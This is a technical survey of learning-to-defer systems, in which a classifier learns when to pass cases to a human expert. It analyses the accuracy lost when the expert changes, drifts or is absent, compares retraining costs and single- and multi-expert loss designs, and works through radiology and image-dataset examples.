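# Learned human-AI deferral when the expert changes, drifts or is absent

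## How a deferral system learns to rely on a particular expert

In learning to defer (L2D), a machine learning system learns both to predict an answer and to decide when to hand the case to a human expert. The expert can be anyone able to answer the same question, such as a doctor or content moderator, and may be wrong. The standard setting is classification, where every case has one correct label from a fixed list. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. They credit Madras and colleagues (2018) with the first framework that took the human's decisions into account.

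*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual example of deferral, from radiology, in which a hospital technician takes the images and the system either makes the diagnosis itself or passes the decision to the radiologist on call. *AI in Practice*, a webinar notice from the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, describes an existing product from the company Sectra that takes over part of the reading by clearing normal chest examinations from the worklist on its own. A system trained to defer goes further by learning from a radiologist's past readings which scans to pass to that radiologist.

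Such a system has two parts, a classifier h and a rejector r. The classifier predicts a label from the input x (here, the scan). If r(x) = 0, the system uses the classifier's label, and if r(x) = 1, the radiologist reads the scan. Coverage is the share of cases left to the classifier. System accuracy is the share of all cases answered correctly, whether by the classifier or the radiologist. If the classifier gets 66 of the 70 scans left to it right, and the radiologist gets 27 of the other 30 right, coverage is 70% and system accuracy is 93%.

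### The system loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form from which later work on changing experts starts. Write y for the true label and m for the expert's answer. The system loss is

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

The symbol 1{·} equals one when the statement inside it holds and zero otherwise, and E averages over cases and over the expert's answers. Only one of the two terms counts for each case, the classifier's error if the classifier answers or the expert's error if the expert does. The loss is therefore the error rate of the whole system, or one minus system accuracy. A hospital that also wants to account for the radiologist's time can add a penalty c(x) to the expert's term.

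The best rule follows from looking at one scan at a time. If the system keeps the scan, its best guess is the most probable label, and the chance of error is one minus the probability of that label. If it defers, the chance of error is one minus the probability that the expert is right. The optimal rejector picks the smaller of these, which means that it defers when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

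Suppose the most probable diagnosis for a scan has probability 0.7. The system should defer to a radiologist who is right on 80% of similar scans but not to one who is right on 60%, even if the latter is the better reader over the whole day's list. An expert can beat even the best possible classifier because the expert may have information that x lacks, such as the patient's history.

The left-hand side of this inequality depends on which expert is available, while the right-hand side depends on the scans and diseases and stays the same whoever is on duty. Tailor and colleagues write the left-hand side as P(m = y | x, E), where E is the available expert. From here on, p stands for this probability for one expert and one input.

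### Learning the rule from past decisions

The system has to estimate p from data. Each training example is a triple (x, y, m) of an input, its true label, and the answer this expert gave. Training minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the number of errors the classifier and rejector make on these triples. Gradient-based training can't minimise the error count directly because the count changes only in jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

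In the surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag, deferral becomes one more class. For K possible labels the network produces K class scores g_1, …, g_K and one deferral score g_d. A softmax turns the scores into positive outputs that sum to one: each output q_i is exp(g_i) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all K + 1 scores. The loss on one triple is

−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_d

The first term pushes up the output for the true label. The second pushes up the deferral output, but only when the expert was right. When the expert was wrong, the loss reduces to the ordinary cross-entropy used to train classifiers, regardless of which wrong label the expert chose. When the expert was right, both terms apply, but the outputs must sum to one, so raising either the true-label output or the deferral output limits how high the other can go. In use, the system defers when g_d is at least as large as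 the highest class score, and otherwise gives the label with that score. Adapting an existing classifier requires one extra output unit and a different loss function.

Averaging the loss over everything that can happen at a fixed x shows why this works. The true label is k with probability P(y = k | x), and the expert is right with probability p, so the expected loss is

−Σ_k P(y = k | x) · log q_k − p · log q_d

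This is a cross-entropy with K + 1 weights. The class weights sum to one and the deferral weight is p, for a total of 1 + p. The derivative with respect to any score g_i is (1 + p) · q_i minus the weight on option i. Setting it to zero gives the optimal outputs:

q_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + p)

q_d = p / (1 + p)

All K + 1 outputs share a denominator, so comparing them is equivalent to comparing p with the class probabilities, which is the optimal rule. For example, if a scan has class probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the expert has p = 0.8, the outputs are about 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the classes and 0.44 for deferral. They sum to one, and the system correctly defers, since 0.8 exceeds 0.7.

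The appendix to Tailor and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the denominator as 1 − p instead of 1 + p. With the numbers above, that would make the four outputs 3.5, 1, 0.5 and 4, which sum to nine, but softmax outputs must sum to one. The error doesn't change the ranking of the options for any p below one, so their conclusion about the optimal rule still holds, but anyone who used the formula to estimate p from a trained network would get the wrong value. The correct inversion is p = q_d / (1 − q_d), though it can give estimates above one. At the optimum q_d never exceeds one half, but the softmax doesn't enforce that limit, and a trained network that outputs 0.6 implies a "probability" of 1.5. In 2022, Verma and Nalisnick proposed a different surrogate, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class and for deferral, which keeps the estimate between zero and one.

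Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that its minimiser makes the same decisions as the optimal rule. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function and averages over the true distribution of cases and answers, so the guarantee is weaker for a small network trained on few triples. The proof also assumes that the answers in use come from the same source as those in training. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) accordingly describes the method as being for "a single fixed expert".

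### How far the expert shapes the system

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the system's accuracy depended strongly on whose answers went into the triples. Mozannar and Sontag kept the photographs and network design the same and varied the simulated expert, who was perfect on the first k categories and guessed at random on the rest. The classifier alone was right on 90.47% of test images. Trained with an expert who knew one category, the system scored 90.41%, so deferral did not improve accuracy. The score rose to 91.00% with an expert who knew two categories, 93.4% with five and 97.30% with eight.

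Mozannar and Sontag ran one test on real human answers, using CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. To simulate an average annotator, they drew one label per image in proportion to the workers' votes. This annotator was right 95.22% of the time, with 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. They used half of the 10,000 images to train a model that predicted where the annotator would err on the main training set, for which they used no human answers. The resulting system was right on 96.29% of the remaining images, at a coverage of about 52%, which is roughly one point better than the annotator alone. Because the annotator is a blend of many workers, the test gives little evidence of how well the method captures one person's habits.

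The expert also affects what the classifier should learn when the model is limited. Such a model cannot be accurate on every case, so it does best to concentrate on those the expert handles badly. With an unlimited model, the best classifier predicts the most probable label regardless of who the expert is. Mozannar and Sontag tested limited models in a setting with two groups of cases, an expert who classified one group as well as the data allowed, and models that could only draw straight boundaries. They weighted the class term by α on cases where the expert was right, so that at α = 0 the classifier ignores those cases. Over 200 simulated trials, training with α = 0 beat a method that trained the classifier and a model of the expert separately and then compared their confidence, by 6.39 percentage points on average. However, the consistency proof holds only at α = 1. A classifier trained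 at α = 0 has also had no training on the cases its expert got right, which becomes a problem when a different expert, or none, is available to take them.

### Several named experts

With J experts, the same construction has K + J scores, including one deferral score per named person, and the rejector either keeps the case or sends it to one of the experts. Under the optimal rule stated in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the classifier answers if its highest class probability is at least as high as every expert's chance of being right on x, and otherwise the case goes to the expert with the best chance. During training, each expert who was right on a case adds a term that raises that expert's own deferral output. The optimal outputs keep their form, but the denominator becomes 1 + p_1 + … + p_J, which is 2.6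 for two radiologists with p = 0.8. Adding a second radiologist with the same skills as the first therefore shrinks every class output without changing the best decision. Each case's weight in training is also multiplied by one plus the number of experts who are right on it. Montreuil and colleagues avoid both effects by giving the classes one softmax and each expert an independent output. Mao and colleagues let each expert have a separate cost, which can combine errors with a fixed charge for the consultation. Their experts are "pre-defined", as in all these designs, so the output layer has a place for each person in the training data but none for a radiologist who joins the staff later.

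### Rejection by the model's confidence alone

An older, simpler design does not model the expert. The system declines a case when its highest class probability falls below a threshold, and a human handles the declined cases. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) calls such methods confidence-based and notes that the threshold depends on a prescribed cost of rejection. If declining costs a constant c, the best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the deferral rule with 1 − c in place of p, so rejection by confidence is the optimal way to defer to an imaginary expert who is right with the same probability, 1 − c, on every case.

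The retrospective study *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* tested an arrangement of this type on real screening records. Its AI system classified mammograms as normal or suspicious and used two thresholds to mark which classifications were confident. The radiologist received the suspicious and uncertain examinations without being told how the AI had classified them. A safety net then flagged the examinations that the AI had classified as suspicious with confidence. The study took the radiologists' decisions from the original screening records. The referral step used no information about what an individual radiologist was good at.

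Mozannar and Sontag measured the effect of this omission using CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy was set separately for images with and without support devices. They compared three methods at every level of coverage: their jointly trained system, a pair of separate models for the classifier's and the expert's confidence, and a threshold on the classifier's confidence alone. The joint system did best and the threshold did worst, except that the threshold matched the pair of models when the simulated radiologist was right 70% of the time on all images, as one would expect if confidence-based rejection assumes an expert of uniform skill.

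A confidence threshold defers the same cases however well the doctor on duty performs. It cannot take into account which kinds of scan a doctor reads well, so it misses the gains from skill that varies from case to case. Because it ignores who the doctor is, a change of doctor cannot make its choices out of date, although the system's accuracy will still fall if a weaker doctor handles the deferred cases.

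A learned rejector lacks this protection because its deferral score encodes one person's p from when the triples were collected. A different person may answer later, such as a radiologist filling in from a neighbouring hospital or a new member of staff. Tailor and colleagues mention both cases and warn that a system trained on the old expert will misallocate cases. The same expert's p can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tires over a shift of more than ten hours and partly recovers after lunch. Sometimes the expert is absent, and the system loss has no term for this because it assumes that every deferred scan gets an answer m.

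## What goes wrong when the expert changes

Suppose a hospital trains its system on radiologist A's past readings, and radiologist B then takes over the deferred scans. If the hospital doesn't update the system, the rejector will keep deferring the kinds of scans that A read better than the classifier, whether or not B also reads them better.

The system can over-defer, sending cases to expert B that the classifier would answer better, or under-defer, keeping cases that B would answer better.

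### The accuracy lost by a frozen rule

Write c(x) for the probability that the classifier is right on case x, and p_A(x) and p_B(x) for the same probability for each expert. The rule for A, r_A, defers when p_A(x) ≥ c(x). The rule for B, r_B, defers when p_B(x) ≥ c(x). When B answers the deferred cases, any rule r gives a system accuracy of

Acc(r) = E[ c(x) + r(x) · (p_B(x) − c(x)) ]

because each deferral replaces the classifier's chance of being right with B's. Subtracting the accuracy of the frozen rule from that of the right rule for B leaves

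Acc(r_B) − Acc(r_A) = E[ (r_B(x) − r_A(x)) · (p_B(x) − c(x)) ]

Where the two rules agree, the first factor is zero and the case adds nothing. Where only the frozen rule defers, the first factor is −1 and B is worse than the classifier, so the product is c(x) − p_B(x). This is the over-deferral loss. Where only the right rule defers, the product is p_B(x) − c(x), which is the under-deferral loss. Both are positive, so the total is

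loss = E[ |p_B(x) − c(x)| · 1{r_A(x) ≠ r_B(x)} ]

The loss is the share of cases where the rules disagree, multiplied by the average gap between B and the classifier on those cases.

Expert A's accuracy affects this formula only by determining the rule. If the classifier is right on 70% of some group of scans, replacing a radiologist who is right on 95% of them with one who is right on 75% causes no loss of this kind, since deferring is still the better choice. The system gets less accurate, but no other rule would do better. Mou and colleagues make the same point about a single expert whose accuracy changes over time. Adapting the rule helps only if the expert's accuracy moves from above the classifier's confidence to below it, or the reverse.

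The derivation doesn't require r_A to be the best rule for A, so the formula also covers a badly trained rejector or one trained on the average of several experts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. They show how often each party is right on 1,000 cases, split into easy and hard ones.

| Group | Cases | Classifier | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
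| Easy | 700 | 96% | 92% | 99% |
| Hard | 300 | 70% | 90% | 60% |

On its own, the classifier gets 672 easy cases and 210 hard cases right, or 88.2% overall. Expert A beats it only on the hard cases, so the system learns to defer those. A gets 270 of them right, and system accuracy rises to 94.2%.

When B replaces A, the frozen rule still defers the hard cases. B gets only 180 of them right, so the system scores 85.2%. The right rule for B does the reverse, deferring the easy cases and keeping the hard ones, and scores 90.3%. The frozen rule therefore loses 5.1 percentage points:

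- Over-deferral costs 3.0 points, because B gets 30 fewer hard cases right than the classifier would.
- Under-deferral costs 2.1 points, because the classifier gets 21 fewer easy cases right than B would.

The frozen system does worse than either the classifier or B would alone, because it gives each the cases that the other handles better. B alone would score 87.3% on the full list.

System accuracy fell by 9.0 points when B arrived, from 94.2% to 85.2%. The frozen rule accounts for 5.1 points of that drop. The other 3.9 would be lost even under the best rule, because B adds less to this classifier than A did. Accuracy did not change on the easy cases but fell from 90% to 60% on the hard ones.

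The hospital would notice over-deferral more easily than under-deferral. Once the true diagnoses are known, its records will show that B misread 120 of the 300 deferred scans. But B will not have read the easy scans, so the records will contain no sign that B is better at those. Switching deferral off would recover the 3.0 points. Recovering the other 2.1 would mean sending B 700 cases instead of 300, which stops being worthwhile if the hospital values B's time at more than 0.03 of an error per case.

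### One rule for three different experts

Tailor and colleagues demonstrated both errors in a two-dimensional simulation. The task was to assign each point, drawn from one of three clusters, to one of two classes. Two clusters each contained a single class, and the third was an even mixture of both, so a classifier could do no better than chance there. They simulated three experts, who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time in every cluster, and trained a standard system on the average of the three.

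This system had no information about which expert was on duty, so it deferred the same region to all of them. It over-deferred to the 1% expert, who did far worse than chance on the points it sent from the mixed cluster, and under-deferred to the 95% expert, keeping points from that cluster on which the classifier did no better than chance. A second system, which was given 60 example decisions from the current expert, never deferred to the worst expert and deferred the whole mixed cluster to the best.

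The loss formula gives an expected loss of 0.49 correct answers for each mixed-cluster point sent to the expert with 1% accuracy, and 0.45 for each one kept from the expert with 95% accuracy. If the clusters are equally common, deferring the whole mixed cluster to the 1% expert lowers system accuracy from about 83% to about 67%.

Averaging the experts explains the over-deferral but not the under-deferral. If the three experts are equally likely, their average accuracy is about 59%, which beats the classifier's 50% on the mixed cluster. The best rule for the average expert would therefore defer that whole cluster, which is also the best choice for the 95% expert. The trained system deferred less than this, probably because its classifier was linear. The straight line that best separates the two pure clusters also runs through the middle of the mixed one, so the classifier's confidence rises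 with distance from the line even though its accuracy on the mixed cluster does not.

An expert who is right only 1% of the time is also unrealistic. In a task with two classes, such an expert is very informative, because reversing every answer would give 99% accuracy. The simulation shows how a single rule can fail in both directions, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a hospital would lose.

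### Specialisation at the price of robustness

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) argue that joint training undermines the assumption, made so far, that the classifier is equally good whichever expert it works with. Their example is online fraud detection, where a model processes most purchases and human analysts review a small share, such as the hardest 5%.

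Leitão and colleagues start from the loss used by Madras and colleagues in 2018, which multiplies the classifier's error on each case by the probability of keeping the case. The classifier learns less from a case as the system becomes more likely to defer it, so the classifier can specialise in the cases it keeps. This improves the team's accuracy while the analysts are at work, but it leaves the classifier what Leitão and colleagues call "useless" on the cases it usually defers. If the analysts become unavailable, the system has no good answer for those cases. The classifier also can't advise the analysts on them, although fraud analysts commonly use a model's score as one piece of evidence.

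In the earlier example, suppose specialisation raises the classifier's accuracy on easy cases from 96% to 98% and lowers it on hard cases from 70% to 50% (these numbers are also invented).

| Who answers deferred cases | General classifier | Specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A, with the rule for A | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Expert B, with the frozen rule | 85.2% | 86.6% |
| Expert B, with the best rule for B | 90.3% | 87.3% |
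| Nobody | 88.2% | 83.6% |

Specialising the classifier gains 1.4 points while A is present and loses 4.6 when no expert is. With B, it lowers the best achievable score by 3.0 points, which changing the rejector cannot recover. The loss formula omits this drop. It gives a loss of only 0.7 points for the frozen rule, down from 5.1, because the specialised classifier is even worse than B on the hard cases, so sending them to B is now the right choice.

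Leitão and colleagues did not measure the effect experimentally, and its extent depends on the training method. Mozannar and Sontag say that the method of Madras and colleagues does not let the model adapt to the expert, which is hard to reconcile with Leitão and colleagues' account. In Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate, the classifier stops learning from cases the expert handles well only when α is zero.

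Joint training can also weaken the classifier by making it underfit, meaning that it learns less from the data than it could. Montreuil and colleagues credit Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) with first showing this for a classifier trained alongside a single expert. They also cite a 2026 result by Liu and colleagues that adding experts can cause underfitting even when the extra experts are redundant. In these cases, the rewards for correct experts distort the classifier's training; the cause isn't that the classifier concentrates on the cases it keeps.

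Leitão and colleagues propose training the classifier first, on all cases, and then learning only who should answer each case. Later researchers developed this idea into what *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) calls the two-stage framework. A change of expert then leaves the classifier's accuracy intact, though the rejector still needs adjusting. This approach gives up the benefit of specialisation, which was large for the linear models in Mozannar and Sontag's simulations. A hospital with a stable staff and a small model might reasonably accept the risk of joint training, while one that relies on rotating locums has more reason to train the classifier separately.

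### When the damage amounts to a collapse

Tailor and colleagues write that a system "will break" if its expert's behaviour changes. Each type of error has an upper limit, so we can use the loss formula to tell when that description is fair.

Over-deferral can lose at most the correct answers that the classifier would have given on the deferred cases. In the worked example, that is 210 answers, or 21 points of accuracy, if B gets every hard case wrong. Under-deferral can lose at most one correct answer for each error the classifier makes on the cases it keeps, which is 28 answers, or 2.8 points. When the classifier is accurate on the cases it keeps, accuracy can therefore collapse only through over-deferral, and only if the system defers many cases. In a fraud system that defers 5% of purchases, over-deferral can lower accuracy by at most five points. That loss could still matter a great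 deal if those purchases include most of the fraud, since system accuracy counts every error equally.

How close a change of expert comes to this limit depends on how much the experts differ. Tailor and colleagues varied that difference in tests on photographs, traffic signs and images of skin lesions. For the photographs, from CIFAR-10, each simulated expert was perfect on one of the ten categories. On the other nine, the expert was right with probability q and otherwise guessed at random. At q = 0.1 the experts were narrow specialists, and at q = 0.95 they were nearly identical. The tests compared a rule for the average expert with rules that adapted to each one. The adaptive rules had their largest advantage when the experts were most specialised, and the advantage shrank as the experts became more alike.

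A rough calculation for the photographs shows why. Assume that the classifier is 90% sure of its answer on every image, and that a rule trained on a cat specialist is now used with a dog specialist.

- At q = 0.1, each expert is right about 19% of the time outside their own category. The frozen rule sends the dog specialist the tenth of the images that look like cats, where the classifier is right 90% of the time. Over-deferral costs about seven points, and under-deferral on the dogs costs only about 0.2.
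- At q = 0.95, each expert is right about 95.5% of the time outside their own category and so beats the classifier everywhere. Both rules defer every image, and the swap costs nothing.

The second result depends on both experts being more accurate than the classifier, or both being less accurate. Two similar experts can still need different deferral rules if the classifier's accuracy falls between theirs, but the accuracy gap is then small on the cases where the rules differ, so using the wrong rule causes only a small loss.

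Real professionals may often be closer to the similar end of this range. Radiologists at one hospital share much of their training, and Tailor and colleagues rely on this kind of shared background when they assume that a new expert resembles earlier ones. Mou and colleagues modelled how a radiologist's performance changes over a week, using a range of accuracy taken from real radiologists, and found that the changes were too small to alter the deferral decision. They had to exaggerate the changes to see a difference between their methods. However, this result concerns variation within one person, and two people may differ from each other by more than that.

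A fixed deferral rule does not adapt to a new expert, and the risk is greatest when that expert's strengths are unfamiliar. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, found that even methods designed to adapt to new experts struggled with those whose behaviour differed from anything in training.

### The shortage of tests on real people

The most direct test would be to train a rule on one person's answers and, without changing the rule, measure the system's accuracy with another person's real answers. None of the main experiments on changing experts does this. Tailor and colleagues used only synthetic experts. Mozannar and Sontag trained a new system for each simulated expert, and their one test on human answers blended multiple annotators into one.

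Mou and colleagues came closer by replaying the actual answers of three crowdworkers from CIFAR-10H in their original order. However, each system was tested with the same worker whose accuracy record had been used in its training, so the test measured the effect of drift within one person, not the effect of switching to another.

The available data make a proper swap difficult. Training a deferral system normally requires the expert's answer to every training case. CIFAR-10H has answers from 2,571 workers, but each labelled only 200 of the 10,000 images. If the images were assigned at random, two workers would share about four. Two hundred answers are also too few to detect a small loss. For one of their three workers, Mou and colleagues measured a difference of 0.8 points between two systems and could not distinguish it from zero. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average, so swapping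 one typical worker for another might well cause a smaller loss than that.

Research on decision support, where the human always makes the final decision and the system chooses what help to show, has a similar gap. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) describes one earlier project as among the few to have run a user study of a fixed policy with people the policy had not been trained on. The loss formula holds whoever the experts are, but researchers have still largely not measured how much a real change of staff would increase the loss.

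## What full retraining costs

The direct way to fix a frozen deferral rule is to retrain the system on the new expert's answers. This takes computing time, and the new expert has to label training cases. The hospital must then test the new rule before using it on patients. Until the new rule is ready, the hospital must rely on the old one or do without deferral.

### Labels and computing time

In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) measured what two standard multi-expert systems require. One is from Hemmer and colleagues (2022). The other, from Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), extends single-expert surrogates such as Mozannar and Sontag's. The March 2026 version of Bary and colleagues' paper gives results for CIFAR-10H and for HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven categories. The last column of this table assumes that an expert spends one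 minute on each image.

| Dataset | Labels per expert | Training time | Labelling time per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 50,000 | 15–42 minutes | 833 hours |
| HAM10000 | 8,000 | 10–22 minutes | 133 hours |

These labels were simulated. CIFAR-10H has human answers only for the 10,000 test images, so Bary and colleagues sampled labels for the 50,000 training images, and the HAM10000 experts were synthetic. The figures measure how much data the methods used, not what any hospital has paid.

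On CIFAR-10H, both systems sent every test image to a human. Verma and colleagues' system was right 99.5% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.95% for the best single expert, so the labels improved only the choice among people. The gain was larger on HAM10000, where the same system reached about 90% when it started from a trained classifier, compared with 80.6% for the best expert and 81% to 84% for the models alone.

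Starting from a trained classifier raised accuracy on HAM10000 by 3.8 to 5.7 points but saved at most 31 seconds on either dataset, because the system kept training the classifier.

A system can learn a useful rule from fewer than 50,000 labels. Bary and colleagues retrained Verma and colleagues' system on subsets of the CIFAR-10H data and compared it with their own method, which trains no rejector and used 1,500 labels per expert. They estimated that Verma and colleagues' system needed between 11,407 and 17,678 labels to be reliably more accurate than theirs, or between 17,196 and 25,879 if its classifier started from scratch. In the first version of their paper, they also surveyed earlier deferral methods, whose training varied too widely to give a typical figure, from 700 to 179,200 labelled samples and from 4 to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

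### Why the expert's time matters most

The slowest system on HAM10000 trained in 22 minutes, and Montreuil and colleagues report training times of about an hour on one high-end graphics processor for each of their benchmarks on real data. Even at ten seconds per image, an expert would need 22 hours to label 8,000 images. Very large models would cost more to train, but a hospital can rent more processors, while only the new radiologist can supply the answers needed for retraining. Methods that adapt from a small context set are attractive mainly because they need fewer of these answers. At one minute per case, 50 cases take 50 minutes.

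How much labelling a hospital needs depends on what has changed:

- When an expert joins, only the newcomer has to label cases. The colleagues' earlier answers remain usable if their accuracy has not changed.
- When an expert leaves, nobody has to label anything. In theory the system doesn't need retraining either, because deleting one deferral output leaves the remaining options in the right order.
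- When a known expert's accuracy drifts, that expert has to label cases again, since the old answers no longer describe how the expert performs.

Labelling also causes most of the delay. At one hour a day, a radiologist would need 133 working days to label 8,000 images. In the worked example, the frozen rule was 5.1 percentage points less accurate than the best rule for expert B. At 100 cases a day, it would make about 680 avoidable errors over those 133 days. Switching deferral off during the wait would reduce that to about 280, since the classifier alone was 2.1 points less accurate than the best rule.

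### Testing the new rule

The hospital also needs test cases that played no part in training. Suppose it expects a system accuracy a of about 94% and wants to measure it to within one percentage point. The usual 95% margin of error for n cases is

1.96 · √( a(1 − a) / n )

which gives about 2,170 cases. If the rule defers 30% of them, the new radiologist has to read about 650, or 11 hours' work at one minute each. Checking for under-deferral as well would mean reading the cases that the classifier keeps, which would take up to another 25 hours. Faster training does not reduce this work.

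In the United States, a deferral system that makes diagnoses would be a medical device. Its maker normally has to submit any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review, and changing which scans a radiologist reads could well do so. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In its guidance on these plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the agency asks the maker to describe the planned changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their risks. A retrained rejector would probably need a new review unless an authorised plan covered retraining for new experts and the rejector passed the plan's tests.

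### Why adding one expert can disturb the others

When a new expert joins the pool, the network needs another deferral output. In the standard design, this changes the optimal value of every existing output, because they all share one denominator. The earlier scan had class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an expert with p = 0.8. Adding a second expert with p = 0.6 raises the denominator from 1.8 to 2.4. The optimal class outputs then fall from 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 to 0.29, 0.08 and 0.04. The first expert's optimal output falls from 0.44 to 0.33, and the new expert's is 0.25.

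The best decision is still to defer to the first expert. In an ideal network, even the old scores could stay as they were, because softmax outputs depend only on the differences between scores. It would be enough to give the newcomer the score

g_new = log p_new + log Σ_k exp(g_k)

where the sum runs over the classes. The difficulty arises when a real network trains on the enlarged loss.

In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the sum of the experts' accuracies in the denominator. As the sum grows, the class outputs shrink and move closer together. In the example above, adding the second expert narrows the gap between the two most probable classes from 0.28 to 0.21. With twenty experts at p = 0.8, the gap would be 0.03. The smaller gap makes the right label harder to separate from the others, and the classifier underfits.

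One test used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and simulated "dog experts". Each expert was right 85% of the time on five kinds of dog, 75% of the time on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Extra experts could only help an ideal system, but the standard system's error rate rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with twenty. The error rate also rose on two image datasets with real human annotators, from 15.2% to 16.7% on MiceBone and from 1.3% to 3.4% on Chaoyang, as the pool grew from two annotators to eight.

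Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on each training case. The denominator becomes one plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it cannot exceed two. With twenty dog experts, the error rate was 41.3%, slightly lower than with four. On MiceBone the error rate now fell as the pool grew, but on Chaoyang it still rose, from 1.2% to 2.0%.

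Montreuil and colleagues found that rewarding only one expert per case during training can stop a system from deferring to a specialist. In their simulation, 15% of cases formed a rare group on which a specialist was right 75% of the time and a generalist 60%. When both were right, the PiCCE loss rewarded whichever had the higher score and lowered the other's. The trained system never sent cases in the rare group to the specialist. Liu and colleagues had proved that PiCCE learns the optimal rule under a condition that this simulation meets, so the failure must come from the training process or the limits of the linear model, not from the ideal minimum of the loss.

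Montreuil and colleagues' decoupled design, with its independent output for each expert, avoids this competition. Its loss on one training case is

−log q_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j) ]

Here the softmax outputs q cover only the classes, and u_j estimates the chance that expert j is right. The value t_j is one if that expert was right and zero otherwise, and λ sets the total weight on the experts. The best value of u_j is p_j regardless of which other experts are in the pool, so adding an expert does not change the best values for the others.

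One experiment on CIFAR-10 used simulated pools of 8 to 32 experts, none more than 70% accurate, and a classifier that was about 91% accurate alone. The standard system's accuracy fell from 81.5% with 8 experts to 71.2% with 32, when it deferred about 70% of the images. The decoupled system's accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 91.9% at every pool size. The test is severe because the best policy with such weak experts is to defer rarely.

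With real human answers from CIFAR-10H, the differences were much smaller. With 5, 10 or 20 experts, the decoupled system scored 96.2% and the standard system about 95.6%. This comparison used one fixed draw of human answers. Adding experts did not visibly lower either score, possibly because Montreuil and colleagues froze the layers that process the image and trained only the final one. Each "expert" was also a slot that different workers filled from image to image, so the test provides little evidence about adding one particular person.

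The shared denominator cannot explain all of the underfitting. Verma and colleagues' surrogate uses separate yes-or-no outputs and has no such denominator, but its error rate in the ImageNet test rose from 45.8% to 66.6%, a larger increase than the standard design's. A likely cause is that the outputs still share the network's earlier layers. Each new expert adds a term to the loss, so a growing part of the training signal in those layers concerns the experts rather than the labels. The decoupled loss limits this by averaging the expert terms, so averaging may matter as much as separating the outputs. However, on the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, the decoupled system kept its accuracy even when the experts' total weight grew with the pool.

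In their main experiments, Montreuil and colleagues train a new system for each size of expert pool rather than adding an expert to a trained system. Their loss suggests that a hospital could instead freeze the existing network and train one extra output for the new expert. This would still require the new expert's answers as training data, and the experiments do not show how well it would work.

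### Cheaper ways to retrain

The two-stage framework saves computing time because a hospital that keeps its classifier fixed retrains only the rejector. The hospital can also reuse its earlier tests of the classifier and need only test the new rejector and the whole system. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) develops the framework for several experts and treats the fixed classifier as one more expert.

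This separation can reduce accuracy only slightly. On Fashion-MNIST with simulated experts, Montreuil and colleagues' decoupled system scored about 95.9% with shared layers for the classifier and rejector and about 95.5% with separate networks. Training those separate networks one after the other instead of together changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. However, the rejector in Mao, Mohri and colleagues' 2023 method uses one softmax for the whole pool, so adding an expert changes the optimal output for everyone else. Two-stage training also doesn't reduce the number of expert answers needed.

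DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce that number by choosing which answers to request. Their algorithm starts with a set of candidate deferral rules and handles the training cases, whose correct labels it already knows, one at a time:

1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It calculates how much the remaining candidate rules disagree about that expert on this case, measured by the largest difference in their losses.
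3. It requests the expert's answer with a probability equal to that disagreement.
4. If it gets an answer, it gives the answer more weight the less likely the request was, so that the estimated losses remain correct on average.
5. It discards candidate rules whose estimated loss is clearly worse than the best.

The algorithm stops querying experts about cases on which the plausible rules already agree. In experiments on several datasets, it matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, and the reduction grew with the number of experts. If some candidate rule fits the data perfectly, the expected number of queries grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of cases, rather than in proportion to it.

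This saving would probably be smaller for a hospital adding one radiologist. The algorithm requests at most one expert's answer per case, so with ten experts it makes at most 10% of the queries that standard training would, however well it chooses them. A hospital that already has its other radiologists' answers gains nothing from this limit and saves only by skipping uninformative cases for the newcomer. Even with the full 60% saving, the newcomer would still have to label 3,200 of the 8,000 skin images, which would take 53 hours.

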